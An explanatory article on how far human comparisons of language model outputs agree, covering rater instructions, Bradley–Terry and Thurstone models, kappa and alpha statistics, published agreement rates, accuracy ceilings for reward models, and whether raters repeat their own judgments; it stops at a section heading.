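# How reliable human comparisons of AI outputs are, and what rater uncertainty means for preference data

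## How comparisons are collected and how their reliability is measured

Human comparisons are one of the main sources of data for training and testing language models. In a comparison, a person called the rater reads a prompt and two outputs that an AI system produced for it, then says which output is better. A large collection of these judgments is called preference data. Developers use comparisons when nobody can write a formula for what they want, such as a clear explanation or a good poem. Lambert writes in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that developers ask people to choose between outputs mainly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

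*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could teach fairly complex behaviour. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on an average pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough for a simulated robot to learn a backflip. Text is harder to compare because two explanations of the same fact can differ in accuracy, length, tone and completeness at once, and the rater has to decide which of these matters more.

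### One comparison from start to finish

For example, a parent asks a language model why the sky is blue and says the answer is for a six-year-old. The model generates two outputs. Output A is two plain sentences about sunlight bouncing around in the air. Output B is a longer, more exact paragraph that uses the word "wavelength". A rater reads both and picks A.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT. For each of about 33,000 training prompts, raters ranked between four and nine outputs, which is faster than comparing them two at a time. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, so four outputs gave six comparisons and nine gave 36.

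The comparisons are used to train a reward model, a separate neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a numerical score. Training adjusts the network until the outputs raters preferred mostly score higher than the ones they rejected. If training works, A scores higher than B, and plain explanations for children also score well on prompts that no rater has seen.

In the last stage, the language model generates outputs for new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels). The reward model scores each output, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards outputs that score well. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model limits how much the training can exploit flaws in the reward model. Human judgments affect this stage only through the scores, so the rater's choice of A, whether careful or careless, influences the finished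 model only through its small effect on the reward model.

Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model's outputs and repeat the process. Lambert says developers generally prefer to compare outputs from the model in training, or from a closely related model, because different models write in different ways. As a result, raters see many pairs of similar outputs. Such pairs already played a large role in the training data for an earlier OpenAI paper. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) also warned that these pairs in particular have no unambiguous right answer.

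### The raters and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To screen candidates, Ouyang and colleagues checked how often each one agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank outputs, with a soft cutoff of 75% for both. They also graded the candidates' own replies to delicate prompts, and asked them for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The screen selected people who think like the researchers, but it apparently did not inflate agreement among raters by much, since a second group hired without it agreed with one another at least as often. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey about themselves, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

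More recent projects are larger and more specialised. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, collected from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters of science prompts needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed work experience in software engineering, and raters of prompts in languages other than English had to be fluent in those languages. Three to five people judged each pair independently, and each wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could search the web but could not use language models.

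The guidelines for raters run to several pages and rank overall helpfulness as the first ground for preference, followed by correctness and then clarity. Raters were to weigh how damaging errors were, not just count them. In one example, about the winner of the Euro 2024 football tournament, an output that correctly names Spain but gets the day and city wrong should beat one that names England but gets the day and city right.

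Such instructions partly determine what the data mean. OpenAI told raters labeling the InstructGPT training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Given the same two outputs, a rater who followed both sets of instructions perfectly could have picked one in training and the other in evaluation.

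The question put to raters can also be made more detailed in three ways. Raters can say how much better an output is, or call a tie, instead of only naming a winner. They can judge a sentence or a step of reasoning instead of the whole output. They can also judge one quality, such as correctness, separately from overall merit. The NVIDIA raters chose among six grades of preference, from one output being "much better" to the other being "much better", and were also asked for separate ratings on five axes. Developers usually reduce graded answers to a winner and a loser before they train a reward model.

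Most comparisons are collected privately under commercial contracts. Lambert writes that a typical small contract costs around $500,000 and delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks, and that much of the early data is too poor to use. According to the same chapter, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outsiders therefore learn about rater reliability from a few published datasets, and it is unclear how well these represent the private ones.

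### The Bradley–Terry model

To train a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater picks A. r_A and r_B are the underlying values of the two outputs, which the reward model's scores are meant to estimate, and exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The probability depends only on the quality gap, r_A − r_B. The rater picks A half the time when the gap is 0, 73% of the time when it is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings estimates how likely one player is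 to beat the other.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an equivalent form of the model in which each item has a positive strength, equal to e raised to its score. A's chance of winning is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An output three times as strong as its rival wins three out of four comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between their quality scores. Under this model, near-unanimity among raters implies a large gap, and an even split implies no gap.

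Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores assign to the rater's choice, and it adjusts the scores to reduce the average penalty. If the scores put A two points above B, the penalty is 0.13 when the rater picked A and 2.13 when the rater picked B.

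Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work out what has to be true for the formula to hold. They assume that each output has one fixed value. A rater drawn at random from some population perceives each output's value plus a personal bias, and picks the output that looks better. The difference between the rater's biases for the two outputs is random, independent from one comparison to the next, and follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. If the curve is normal instead, the formula becomes an older model that L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, which makes similar predictions. The shape of the curve probably matters less than three other assumptions.

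One assumption is that all the qualities of an output fit on a single scale. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things that a reward model has to compress into one number. If they do not fit, choices can form a circle, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes to different qualities deciding different comparisons. Suppose a rater prefers the shorter output unless the longer one is much more accurate. Output A is short and rough, B is middling on both counts, and C is long and exact. The rater picks A over B and B over C for brevity, but C over A for accuracy, and no set of three scores can reproduce all three choices. Asking the rater to rank the three outputs cannot reveal the circle, because a ranking has to put one output first and another last.

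The formula also requires errors to be independent. Comparisons taken from one ordering are not, and Ouyang and colleagues found them so correlated that a reward model overfitted after a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs together. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt as a unit. Under Bradley–Terry, errors should also almost disappear when the gap between two outputs is large, but people misclick and lose concentration however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which leaves an error rate of 5% even for the easiest pairs.

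The third assumption is that raters are interchangeable. If half of all raters firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B, the data look the same as if every rater chose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying the types of rater in a mixed population requires rankings of three or more outputs, not just comparisons of two.

Checking the reliability of comparisons requires people to judge the same thing repeatedly. Sun and colleagues note that 130 models on the public ranking site Chatbot Arena had accumulated more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 on average. In reward model training, by contrast, each output typically appears in only one comparison. With one answer per pair, researchers cannot tell whether another rater would have chosen differently, or whether the same rater would choose differently next week.

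### Agreement, consistency, accuracy and validity

Agreement is how often two different raters give the same answer to the same comparison. Consistency is how often one rater gives the same answer when shown the same comparison again. Accuracy is how often raters' answers match a known correct one. Validity is whether the answers measure what the developer wants to know. People often use "reliable" to mean any of these, but one can be high while another is low.

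Agreement can be high while accuracy is low. For example, if one output answers a history question with the wrong date in a confident, well-written paragraph and another gives the right date hesitantly, every rater may pick the confident one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions this tendency to reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

Each rater's consistency can be high while agreement between raters is low. For example, if one rater always prefers a short explanation of why the sky is blue and another always prefers an exact one, each will make the same choice in ten repeated comparisons, but the two will never agree.

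Comparisons can have high accuracy but low validity. For example, a developer who wants a tutor that helps pupils understand algebra might ask raters which output reaches the correct solution. The raters may be right nearly every time, but their answers don't show which explanation a pupil would learn from.

Validity can be high while consistency is low. For example, the parent who wrote the blue-sky prompt might choose between two nearly identical explanations by reading them aloud to the child. That measures just what the developer wants to measure, but the parent might choose differently the next evening. A single choice is therefore weak evidence, and only the average of many would be accurate.

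Agreement is the easiest of the four to measure, since it only takes a second person. Accuracy can only be measured against a known answer, which many prompts lack. Validity is the hardest to establish. InstructGPT's raters had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' reading of a request could differ from what the user meant. Having the same pool of raters grade the finished model does not help. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls that practice "perilous", since a good grade shows that the model has fitted the raters' judgments but not whether those judgments capture what matters.

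### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of comparisons on which two raters gave the same answer. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs, with the following result.

| | Rater 2 picks left | Rater 2 picks right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks left | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater 1 picks right | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 40 + 35 = 75 pairs, or 75%. Two people who answered without reading would also agree fairly often, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Its formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. Here p_e is 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative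 values mean less.

When each output is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, chance agreement on a plain two-way choice is close to one half. Kappa is then roughly twice the agreement rate, minus one, so the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the recorded answers were assigned at random. Alpha works for any number of raters, allows missing answers, and can count small disagreements on a graded scale as less serious than large ones. For the table above, it is also 0.50. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard the rest. By that convention, preference data with 75% agreement would be discarded. But the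 convention was developed for trained readers sorting texts into categories, and it seems too strict for a reward model that averages over tens of thousands of comparisons, at least if the errors are random.

Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely on the same ratings. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants apply a user's remembered preferences in the right situations. To validate the test, two people checked whether each of 200 pairs of test situations was properly controlled. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs. The agreement expected by chance at those acceptance rates was also 99.5% (1 × 0.995 + 0 × 0.005), so kappa was exactly 0. These checks were not preference judgments, but both statistics are calculated the same way for preference data.

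Neither the kappa of zero nor the 99.5% agreement shows how well the two people judged. They accepted 199 of the 200 pairs and disagreed about the other, which only one of them called faulty, so the exercise gave almost no information on whether they could recognise a faulty pair. Somebody who clicked "accept" 200 times without reading would have matched the second person just as often. When the same two people judged whether a preference applied in each of 400 situations, they agreed slightly less often, 99.25% of the time, but kappa was 0.985. Their answers divided about evenly between yes and no, which gave them plenty of chances to disagree.

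Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, if most cases fall into one category. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it starts to appear when one category covers more than about 60% of cases. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives an example with high agreement and negative kappa. Another coefficient, AC1, stays close to the raw agreement in such cases, but it adds no information beyond the counts. Random ordering mostly prevents the problem in plain two-way comparisons. It can still occur when raters look for rare faults, or when one answer, such as a tie, dominates.

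An agreement figure also depends on which answers it includes. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for their dataset, far above the roughly 0.45 for InstructGPT. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so "A is slightly better" against "B is slightly better" counts as a small disagreement, even though the two raters chose different winners. More importantly, Wang and colleagues calculated the figure after filtering the answers. They kept the three that agreed most closely out of the three to five collected for each pair, and dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. They name this filtering as one reason for the high figure. Two of the same raters would presumably agree less on a new pair before any filtering.

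## Agreement between raters, and how it falls as outputs become more alike

Two people comparing the same pair of language model outputs usually pick the same winner 60% to 80% of the time. The rate was nearly the same in a 2020 OpenAI project (72%) and a 2026 study (71.4%), although models improved greatly in between. Agreement depends heavily on how much the two outputs differ in quality, which a single published percentage does not show.

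### Published agreement rates

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* asked raters to pick the best of four outputs, so two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of these choices. They agreed with the hired raters on only 46% of choices between summaries and 38% of choices between texts meant to sound positive. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.47 for 60% agreement and about 0.17 for 38%.

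Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured how often hired raters and researchers agreed on which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. They excluded comparisons on which anyone was indifferent, so chance agreement was 50%. Hired raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. On the subset that the researchers had judged most often, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (plus or minus 4 points) and with the hired raters 77% of the time (plus or minus 2). The hired raters did well partly because the team trained them on shared examples and kept only those who agreed with it often enough. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion can expose errors, but it can also lead one person to give in, so the 95% does not measure independent judgment.

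The InstructGPT prompts covered a much wider range of tasks, but raters agreed at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the raters who supplied the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had not taken a screening test. Agreement by chance would be roughly 50%.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found less agreement. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at every turn. On about 320 of these comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers around 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor; chance is 50%. They had chosen crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, not for agreement, and had mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. The sample may also have been unusually hard, since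 the reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. On the other hand, the dataset excluded every comparison in which the crowdworker had expressed only the weakest available preference, so at least one person had seen a fairly clear difference in each remaining pair.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the individual answers from two datasets in which several raters judged each pair. In one of them, MultiPref, four raters judged each of 10,000 pairs. They could prefer either output, slightly or significantly, or call a tie. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268. On 39% of the pairs, some raters preferred one output and some the other, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

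In HelpSteer2, three to five raters judged each of 12,000 pairs, but they never compared the outputs directly. They gave each output its own helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the two scores as the preference. Kappa was 0.389, and raters took opposite sides on 24% of pairs. This does not necessarily make HelpSteer2's raters more reliable. Separate five-point scores probably coincide often, and equal scores count as ties, not as opposition. If only significant preferences count, HelpSteer2 has the larger share of opposed pairs, 15% against 11%. (Zhang and colleagues trace most of the splits in both datasets to taste and unclear prompts.)

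The HelpSteer2 kappa covers all the answers collected, including those on high-disagreement pairs that the public release omits, so it is not comparable with the 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, which is based on filtered data.

The 39% share of opposed pairs and the 72% agreement rate aren't directly comparable, because four raters have more opportunities to split than two. Suppose each of four raters independently has an 85% chance of picking the better output. Any two will disagree on 25.5% of pairs, but all four will make the same choice on only 52%, so they will split on the other 48%.

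Most of the other recent figures fall in the same range. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from two crowdworkers per pair. *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, used university students. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, used four screened raters per pair. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had three PhD students judge answers to Chinese prompts drawn from university subjects. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used 16 experts, with three judging each pair of research reports. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) asked three computer science undergraduates which of two proposals would make the better next experiment.

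| Study | Outputs compared | Answer options | Chance level | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Reddit summaries | A, B or equal | 33–50% | 69% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Assistant replies | A, B or equal | 33–50% | 70.1% |
| *RMB* | Replies judged on helpfulness | Preferred output | 50% | 70% |
| *RMB* | Replies judged on harmlessness | Preferred output | 50% | 86% |
| *HREF* | Responses to instructions | Preferred output | 50%, or less if ties count | 67.0% |
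| Jin and colleagues | Answers in Chinese | A, B or tie | 33–50% | 76.7–80.0% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Research reports | A or B | 50% | 71.4% |
| Wang, Yuan and colleagues | Research proposals | A, B or tie | alpha of 0 | alpha of 0.238 |

With three answer options, chance agreement depends on how often raters call a tie. It is 33% if they use all three answers equally and approaches 50% if they almost never call one.

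Agreement also varies with the subject and the kind of task. For the research reports, kappa ranged from 0.348 on the arts to 0.503 on law and regulation, equivalent to about 67% and 75% agreement. In *HREF*, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. Agreement on harmlessness in *RMB* was 86%, probably because the difference is easy to see when one reply goes along with a dangerous request and the other refuses. When Bansal and colleagues also had people compare outputs to two different prompts and judge which answered its own prompt better, agreement on summaries dropped from 69% to 62%.

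Whether raters may decline to choose affects the result even more. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, had trained in-house raters and external raters hired from the general public compare 209 pairs of outputs from one model. Both groups could call the first output better, worse or equal in quality. They gave the same answer on 70% of the pairs, compared with 33% if both had picked among the three options at random, and named opposite winners on 4.5%, compared with 22% at random. On the remaining quarter, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

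When Yan and colleagues counted only items that at least one group had judged "better" or "worse", the two groups' verdicts matched on 77% and were opposed on 6.5%. The other 16.5% must be items on which one group called a tie. When both groups picked a winner, they therefore picked the same one about 92% of the time (77 out of 83.5). The same answers can be reported as 70% or 92% agreement.

These numbers also allow a rough estimate of agreement without the tie option. At least one group called a tie on about 42% of the items. If forced choices on those items had matched half the time, overall agreement would have been around 74%, close to the 72–77% that OpenAI reported for two-way choices. Most of the disagreement in two-way choices seems to come from pairs that somebody would have called equal, and only a little from firm opposing views. Yan and colleagues report no agreement rates within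 either group, so their comparison cannot show how much the in-house raters' training mattered.

### Agreement as a function of the quality gap

Thurstone's 1927 model, the "law of comparative judgment", uses disagreement between judgments to measure how far apart two things are on a scale. Thurstone supposed that the same thing makes a slightly different impression on each occasion, with the impressions scattered in a bell curve around a typical value. When two things have typical values far apart, their curves barely overlap and judgments nearly always go the same way, but as the values get closer, the curves overlap more and judgments reverse more often. Psychologists could therefore use the share of reversals to build scales for qualities that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of crimes.

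In modern notation, the law is:

P(A beats B) = Φ((v_A − v_B) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2c·s_A·s_B))

v_A and v_B are the typical values, s_A and s_B measure how widely the impressions scatter, c is the correlation between a person's impressions of the two things, and Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point. Bradley–Terry uses a logistic curve instead and fixes the amount of scatter.

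Either model predicts agreement. Let p be the probability that a rater picks the better output. If two raters judge independently, they both pick it with probability p × p, and they both pick the worse one with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). So:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater comparing two outputs with a quality gap of 1 picks the better one with probability 0.731. Two independent raters both pick the better output 53.4% of the time and both pick the worse one 7.2% of the time, so they agree about 61% of the time.

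| Quality gap | Chance that one rater picks the better output | Agreement between two raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 0.82 |

Agreement rises slowly at first as the gap between outputs widens. For small gaps, the excess over 50% grows with the square of the gap, so doubling the gap from 0.5 to 1 raises the excess from 3 points to nearly 11. Agreement can therefore be low even when one output is really better. At a gap of 0.5, two raters agree only about 53% of the time, but each picks the better output 62% of the time, and a few hundred such judgments would leave little doubt about which output is better.

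The formula holds whether individual raters are unsure or firmly disagree with one another, but only if they judge independently. Raters who sit together or follow the same shortcut, such as picking the longer output, will agree more often than the formula predicts from the true gap in quality.

Lapses of attention limit agreement even on the easiest pairs. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 5% error rate for these pairs, which means two raters can agree on them at most 90.5% of the time.

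Outputs with similar wording can differ in quality. Two explanations may match word for word except for one date, which is right in A and wrong in B. A rater who checks the date will pick A almost every time. Thurstone's correlation term covers this case, because the rater's opinion of the shared text affects both impressions equally and cancels out. If impressions of each output have a standard deviation of 1 and their averages differ by 1, two raters agree about 64% of the time when each rater's impressions of the two outputs are uncorrelated, and about 89% of the time when the correlation is 0.8. Raters should disagree most about outputs that differ in many ways but are about equally good overall.

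### Evidence from close and distant pairs

Stiennon and colleagues' own ratings fit the prediction. They agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person, and about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning. If all pairs of each type had the same gap, that gap would be about 2.1 for the first type and 1.2 for the second.

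*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) covered six systems that write long research answers, several of them similar in quality. Agreement was substantially higher when the researchers recalculated it on the same task for just three systems, one strong, one middling and one weak. In the study by Wang, Yuan and colleagues, the undergraduates agreed poorly on proposals from four leading models, but when a crude template had produced one of the two proposals, they picked the real one in 11 of 12 judgments. Larger differences between outputs may also explain the relatively high agreement that Jin and colleagues found. Their outputs came from 65 models of very different sizes, and for each prompt they sorted the outputs into five clusters and took one from each, so the PhD students rarely saw near-duplicates.

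Bai and colleagues sorted test comparisons by the difference between a reward model's scores for the two outputs, then checked how often the crowdworker who judged each pair had picked the higher-scoring one. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the results followed the Bradley–Terry curve very closely. Training had fitted the scores to that same curve, so the match is weaker support than it looks. It does show that human choices become less predictable as the score gap shrinks, at about the expected rate.

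*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that scores from reward models and other automated judges correlate less with human ratings on pairs that many raters considered similar in quality. Part of that drop is a statistical effect, because correlations tend to shrink when the ratings hardly vary.

The most direct human test is in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces SAGE, a set of questions for measuring how coherent a judge's comparisons are. Each question has six outputs, which form 15 pairs. In the easy version, the outputs come from six models ranging from very weak to very strong. In the hard version, they all come from one capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a separate reward model gave them scores that were closer together. Twenty graduate students judged the outputs for a sample of 50 questions, with ties allowed.

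SAGE presents every pair in both orders and derives two measures from the judgments. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the judgment changes when the order is reversed, including changes between a tie and a win. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of judgments that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties permitted. It also captures circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

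The students' instability was 0.145 on the easy sets and 0.332 on the hard ones. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that nobody could answer from memory. The figures therefore measure disagreement between people, plus any effect of the order, rather than one person's consistency. They correspond to agreement of 85.5% on the easy sets and 66.8% on the hard ones. For an AI judge, the same measure compares the judge with itself, so the instability of 0.250 that Feng and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard sets does not mean that it was more consistent than a person.

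The study confirms the prediction that agreement falls as outputs get closer in quality. Haste can't explain the lower agreement on hard pairs, since graduate-level researchers in a timing test spent an average of 10.4 minutes on a hard pair and 7.3 on an easy one. If raters had chosen between two options and every pair within a version had the same gap, the two agreement rates would correspond to gaps of about 2.5 and 1.3. But the study cannot confirm the exact curve, because students could also declare ties, with two ties counted as agreement and a tie against a winner as a conflict, and because the easy version mixes pairs of neighbouring models with pairs from opposite ends of the range.

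Order violations rose even more steeply, from 2.239 to 6.523 changes per question. Most of the increase follows from the instability, though Feng and colleagues take it as a sign that human judgments lack logical order. Every pair with conflicting answers needs at least one change, and at the measured rates, 15 pairs contain an average of 2.2 conflicts on the easy sets and 5.0 on the hard ones. Circular preferences and similar inconsistencies between pairs therefore account for less than 0.1 changes per easy question and about 1.5 per hard one. These may not reflect confusion in any single student, because answers from several people with different but consistent preferences can also form a circle.

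### The accuracy ceiling

Disagreement among raters limits how well any model can predict their choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the 71.4% agreement among its experts as a practical upper bound for models trained on their judgments. Its model predicted 65.68% of choices correctly, and the paper concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than weakness in the model. But the true limit is at least as high as the agreement rate and may be higher.

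A good predictor can agree with a random person more often than two random people agree with each other, because its choices don't have to be noisy. Suppose that on every pair, 80% of people would pick A. Two random people would agree 68% of the time (0.64 for both picking A plus 0.04 for both picking B), but a predictor that always picks A would match a random person 80% of the time.

Real datasets contain pairs of many kinds, so the general case takes a little more work. For each pair, let p be the share of judgments that favour the more popular output, and let m = 2p − 1 be the margin. The margin is 0 when opinion is evenly split and 1 when it is unanimous. The best possible predictor always names the more popular output, so it is right with probability p = (1 + m)/2. Two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + m²)/2. Averaging over all pairs gives:

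ceiling = (1 + average of m) / 2

R = (1 + average of m²) / 2

Here R is the agreement rate. Because m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m, so the ceiling can't be lower than R. The average of m also can't exceed the square root of the average of m², which is √(2R − 1). Therefore:

R ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2

If two raters agree 70% of the time, the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy is between 70% and 82%. It is 70% if raters are unanimous on 40% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, because the predictor can match every judgment on the unanimous pairs but only half of those on the split ones. It is 82% if every pair is equally hard, with 82% of judgments favouring the same output.

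Most real data probably lie in between. If Bradley–Terry holds and the quality gaps follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, raters agree about 70% of the time and the ceiling is about 78%.

Several results show models agreeing with people more often than people agree with one another. In Jin and colleagues' data, the three PhD students agreed with one another 78.4% of the time on average, while GPT-4 agreed with them 83.7% of the time. Bai and colleagues' largest reward model was trained only on data from crowdworkers, yet it agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, presumably because training averaged out some of the crowdworkers' errors.

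A result from Stiennon and colleagues hints at where their data lie in this range. Replacing one rater's label with the most common answer from three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If every pair had been either unanimous or evenly split, voting would not have changed agreement, since the majority of three coin tosses predicts a fourth no better than one toss does. If every pair had been equally hard, a vote of three would have raised agreement to about 78%. The observed 77% is close to that, so the ceiling for these summaries was probably well above 72%. This estimate is rough because it treats researchers and hired raters as one population.

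For InstructGPT, the 72.6% agreement is consistent with a ceiling between 72.6% and 83.6%. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the raters who supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6%. On the first figure, the models may have been almost at the ceiling or 11 points below it. For the research reports, the upper end is 82.7%, so the model, at 65.68%, could be 6 to 17 points below its ceiling. The data are not enough to conclude that ambiguous pairs cause most of its errors.

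These limits apply when a predictor gives the same answer for every rater and is tested on single judgments in two-way comparisons. A predictor that uses information about a particular rater's tastes can do better. The limits are also usually higher when the test labels are majority votes, because voting removes some of the noise from the labels.

Adding a third rater to each pair does not narrow the range, because the rate at which all three agree depends only on R and equals (3R − 1)/2. For the research reports this gives 57.1%, close to the experts' actual rate of 57.8%. A fourth rater does add information, because when R is 70%, all four would agree on 47.5% of pairs at the bottom of the range and 44.5% at the top. Telling these rates apart takes thousands of pairs. MultiPref has enough, although its tie option complicates the calculation.

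## Whether a rater gives the same answer twice

When raters disagree, an agreement rate cannot show whether they hold firm preferences or are close to guessing. To find out, researchers have to give the same raters the same comparison again.

### Taste and wavering

For a given pair, let q be the probability that a particular rater picks output A on any one occasion. A rater who judges the pair twice, without remembering the first answer, gives the same answer both times with probability q² + (1 − q)². Averaging this over all raters and subtracting the agreement between two different raters leaves a simple result:

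consistency − agreement = 2 × (variance of q across raters)

If every rater chooses by tossing a coin, each rater's probability of picking A, q, is 0.5. The variance of q across raters is then 0, and consistency and agreement are both 50%. If half the raters always pick A and the other half always pick B, the variance is 0.25, agreement is still 50%, and consistency is 100%. The gap between consistency and agreement measures how much raters' stable preferences differ.

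Few researchers collect the data needed to calculate how often a rater gives the same answer twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Many of the 56 collected the repeat judgments in the same session, when people can answer from memory. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, report that existing benchmarks for generated text contain no repeated human judgments.

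In their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues had sixteen crowdworkers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. They chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and the tasks ranged from spotting offensive language to deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On average, the crowdworkers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched another person's 66.7% of the time. They therefore disagreed with themselves on 25.8% of labels and with each other on 33.3%. By this comparison, about three quarters of the disagreement between people came from wavering, carelessness or changes of mind, and the rest came from stable differences in judgment.

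*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports a similar split for hate speech. In the study, 22 bilingual annotators labeled 96 texts as hateful or not, then labeled them again two to eight weeks later. They repeated 74.5% of their own labels and agreed with one another on 64.2%. The group's majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of texts. Individual annotators repeated between 20.0% and 91.6% of their labels. Random guessing would normally repeat about 50%, so the annotator at 20.0% had probably read the task or the buttons differently in the two rounds.

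Abercrombie and colleagues proposed diagnosing single texts in the same way. If raters disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, the text is a matter of taste, and if they also change their own answers, it is ambiguous or difficult. Their own test did not support this. Two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but they often disagreed with each other (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47), and the final categories were not significantly related to the measured rates of agreement and consistency. Repeated ratings can separate taste from wavering across a whole dataset, but with 16 people per text they are weak evidence about any single text.

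### A repeated test of comparisons

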